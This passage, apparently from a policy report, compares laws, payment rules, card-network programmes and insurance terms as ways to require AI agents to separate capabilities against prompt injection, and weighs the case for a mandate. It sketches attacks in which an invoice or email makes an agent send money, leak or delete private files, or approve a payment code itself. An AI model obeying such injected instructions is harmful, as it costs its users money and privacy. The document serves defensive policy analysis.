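| AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding law; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | No; requires resistance to attack | Yes, and human oversight is compulsory |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Binding law; reporting applies now, main duties from December 2027 | No; requires secure defaults and little exposure | Yes, if the risk assessment supports them |
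| GDPR | Binding law; applies now | No; requires appropriate security | Yes, if appropriate to the risk |
| FTC Act | Binding law; applies now | No; forbids unfair and deceptive practices | Yes, if reasonable |
| NIST overlays for agents | Proposed | Not yet settled | Not yet settled |
| British and allied guidance | Advice | Yes, as separated roles or reduced privileges | Yes, as further layers |
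| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | No; recommends limits on tools and data | Yes |
| Frontier Model Forum brief | Industry paper | Yes, as an option for higher-risk uses | Yes |
| OWASP list | Industry paper | No; recommends least privilege and least agency | Yes |

### Who pays for a tricked payment

Suppose malicious instructions in an invoice cause an agent to transfer $2,000 from its user's American bank account to a thief. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, who bears the loss depends on whether the transfer was unauthorised. If it was, a customer whose access details were stolen generally loses at most $50 if they report the theft within two business days of learning of it, or $500 if they report it later. Carelessness does not raise these limits, but the customer can lose more if they fail to report an unauthorised transfer shown on a bank statement for over 60 days.

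The bank can plausibly argue that the transfer was authorised. Under the rules, a transfer is not unauthorised if it was made by a person to whom the customer "furnished" access to the account, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop that person's transfers. The customer willingly gave the agent access. But the thief had no authority to start a transfer, and regulators have said that a customer who is tricked into revealing login details has not "furnished" them. The rules were written for people and do not specify whether an agent is a person with borrowed access or merely the customer's tool.

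The bank loses $1,950 and the customer $50 if the customer wins, but the customer loses the full $2,000 if the bank wins. The agent's vendor pays nothing in either case unless a contract or a court requires it to. Credit cards have a similar $50 limit, but it does not protect a customer whose agent had apparent authority to use the card. The shop often bears the loss in online card fraud, and it can do even less than a bank to change how an agent reads email.

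Under European law, a bank must normally refund a payment that its customer did not authorise. The customer bears up to €50 of the loss, or all of it if they were grossly negligent. A court might ask whether giving an agent free use of an account was grossly negligent, but that would be hard to say of someone who left a well-known product on its default settings. Britain also requires banks to refund up to £85,000 to many victims who are deceived into sending a transfer themselves. It is unclear whether deceiving a customer's software counts as deceiving the customer.

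The EU also has the closest thing to a separation rule in current law. Since 2019, European payment law has required banks to authenticate customers for most online payments with a code that works only for a specific amount and payee, and to show the customer both. If an attacker changes the account number, the code no longer works. This resembles the exact-message approval that was secure in Dongol's examples. The protection fails if the agent can read the code and approve the payment itself.

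A bank may skip the check for payees on a list the customer has approved, and for many payments of up to €30. It may also skip the check when its own risk analysis, in effect an action classifier, finds that a payment looks low-risk. To use this last exception for card payments of up to €500, the provider must keep fraud at or below 0.01% of the value of such payments. For payments of up to €100, the limit is 0.13%. Meta and OpenAI have not given a comparable threshold for relaxing their own precautions.

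### Card networks and insurers

In 2025, Visa and Mastercard both announced programmes for purchases by AI agents. A participating agent identifies itself and pays with a token that stands in for the card number, and the customer can limit what the token may buy. These conditions apply only to agents that join a programme. An agent that types an ordinary card number into a shop's website doesn't have to meet them, and the shop may not know it is dealing with an agent.

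Card networks could go further by changing who bears the loss, as they did in 2015 to move American shops to chip cards. They might make an agent's vendor liable for a disputed purchase unless the customer had approved the shop and the amount, or had set a fixed limit that covered them. This would not require legislation. Vendors would probably build in a fixed check for that approval or limit, because otherwise they would have to pay for every purchase caused by a successful prompt injection.

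Insurers have so far been more inclined to exclude AI than to specify how it should work. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI claims from general liability cover. Such an exclusion gives a business a reason to avoid agents, but no reason to prefer one with separated capabilities, because the business loses cover with either kind.

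Some crime insurance policies pay for fraudulent transfers only if staff confirmed a change of bank details by calling a number they already had. If insurers applied the same condition to AI agents, it would require a check the attacker's message cannot influence. Insurers have also made login security a condition of cover. After a ransomware attack on one customer, it turned out that the customer had not used multi-factor authentication as it had stated. Travelers sued in 2022 to cancel the customer's cyber policy, and the customer agreed.

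For this to spread to agents, insurers need to know which designs lead to smaller losses, and far too few incidents have been recorded for them to tell. They also sell mainly to businesses, so no underwriter asks a household about the settings of an agent that runs its inbox.

Both routes are also better at protecting money than secrets. The victim of a stolen payment can dispute it and get a refund, and whoever pays the refund has a reason to prevent the next theft. When a stranger obtains someone's private letters, no bank owes a refund, and the victim has to prove damage to get compensation under the GDPR. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to software that comes onto the market after 9 December 2026, cover the destruction of personal files but not purely financial loss or a breach of privacy on its own. A family might therefore have a product liability claim against the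 vendor if an injection made an agent delete their photographs, but probably not if it made the agent send them to a stranger.

### The case for a mandate and the case against

The argument for a mandate begins with the vendor, which has little reason to give up convenience if it bears little of the loss when private mail is stolen. A vendor that voluntarily adds strict limits may also lose customers to one that doesn't. A rule that applied to both would remove that disadvantage and prevent either from suddenly switching the protection off. Waiting may also allow more breaches, as happened with SQL injection, where a decade of breaches preceded better defaults.

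The strongest objection to requiring capability separation by law is that the law would fix a design while designs are still changing. A legislature that copied the best-known architecture in 2025 would have chosen CaMeL, which cannot change its plan partway through a task. A law that counted capabilities per session would also have missed attacks that are stored in an agent's memory and take effect in a later session. Vendors could technically comply by splitting an agent into two sessions that pass information to each other. And if models become almost perfectly resistant to prompt injection, the law would keep restricting agents for very little benefit, because legislatures are slow to repeal security rules.

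A mandate could also favour large firms. Meta can build isolated machines and a compulsory checkpoint for each customer, and can pay lawyers to document them. A small company may have only a model and some connectors, and separated designs need extra computing, which adds to the burden. Open-source projects have no compliance department. If commercial agents became much less useful, some people would switch to running OpenClaw on their own computers, with weaker protection than the restricted products offered.

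The Frontier Model Forum considers granting an agent permissions only for the current task and withdrawing them afterwards, but notes that much of an agent's value lies in recurring work, such as updating a calendar each day from the inbox. A person with a disability who relies on an agent for correspondence could lose more from frequent approval requests than someone who uses one to book restaurants.

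These objections are convincing against a law that prescribes an architecture, but much weaker against one that prescribes a result for a few irreversible actions. A rule could prohibit a personal agent from sending private data to a recipient the user has never approved unless a check outside the model permits it. CaMeL, a contact list and a simple confirmation screen could all comply, and a small developer could build the last two in an afternoon. The rule could also allow a classifier to replace the check once independent, adaptive tests put its failure rate below a published threshold, similar to the one European payment law uses for fraud.

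Such a rule would still annoy people whose agents write to many strangers, and people can game tests. It would also need a definition of "private data" that includes a password reset email but not a lunch invitation. A rule limited to attachments, login codes and forwarded messages would miss some leaks, but software could apply it without using a model.

### Which sectors are closest

Payment rules are furthest along. European banks already have to tie approval to an exact payee and amount, card networks can change who bears losses by changing their own rules, and the loss from each failure can be measured in money. A regulator would only need to add that an agent cannot give the approval itself. Since January 2025, the EU's digital resilience law, DORA, has also required financial firms to limit access to their systems to what approved functions need, so a bank that gave its own agents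 unrestricted access would have to justify it.

American federal agencies may come next, because they would have to take account of a finished NIST overlay. Suppliers that want government contracts would then have a reason to build for it. The allied guidance is partly meant for operators of critical infrastructure, and the agencies that wrote it are likely to have a say in later rules for those operators. In health care, American law already restricts access to patient records, and a proposal from January 2025 would require hospitals to divide their networks into segments. Segmentation would contain a hijacked agent but would not stop it from misusing the mail account it was given.

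Consumer email is the furthest from having a binding rule. It has no equivalent of the payee check, no regulator that approves products before launch, and no institution that has to reimburse people whose messages are stolen.
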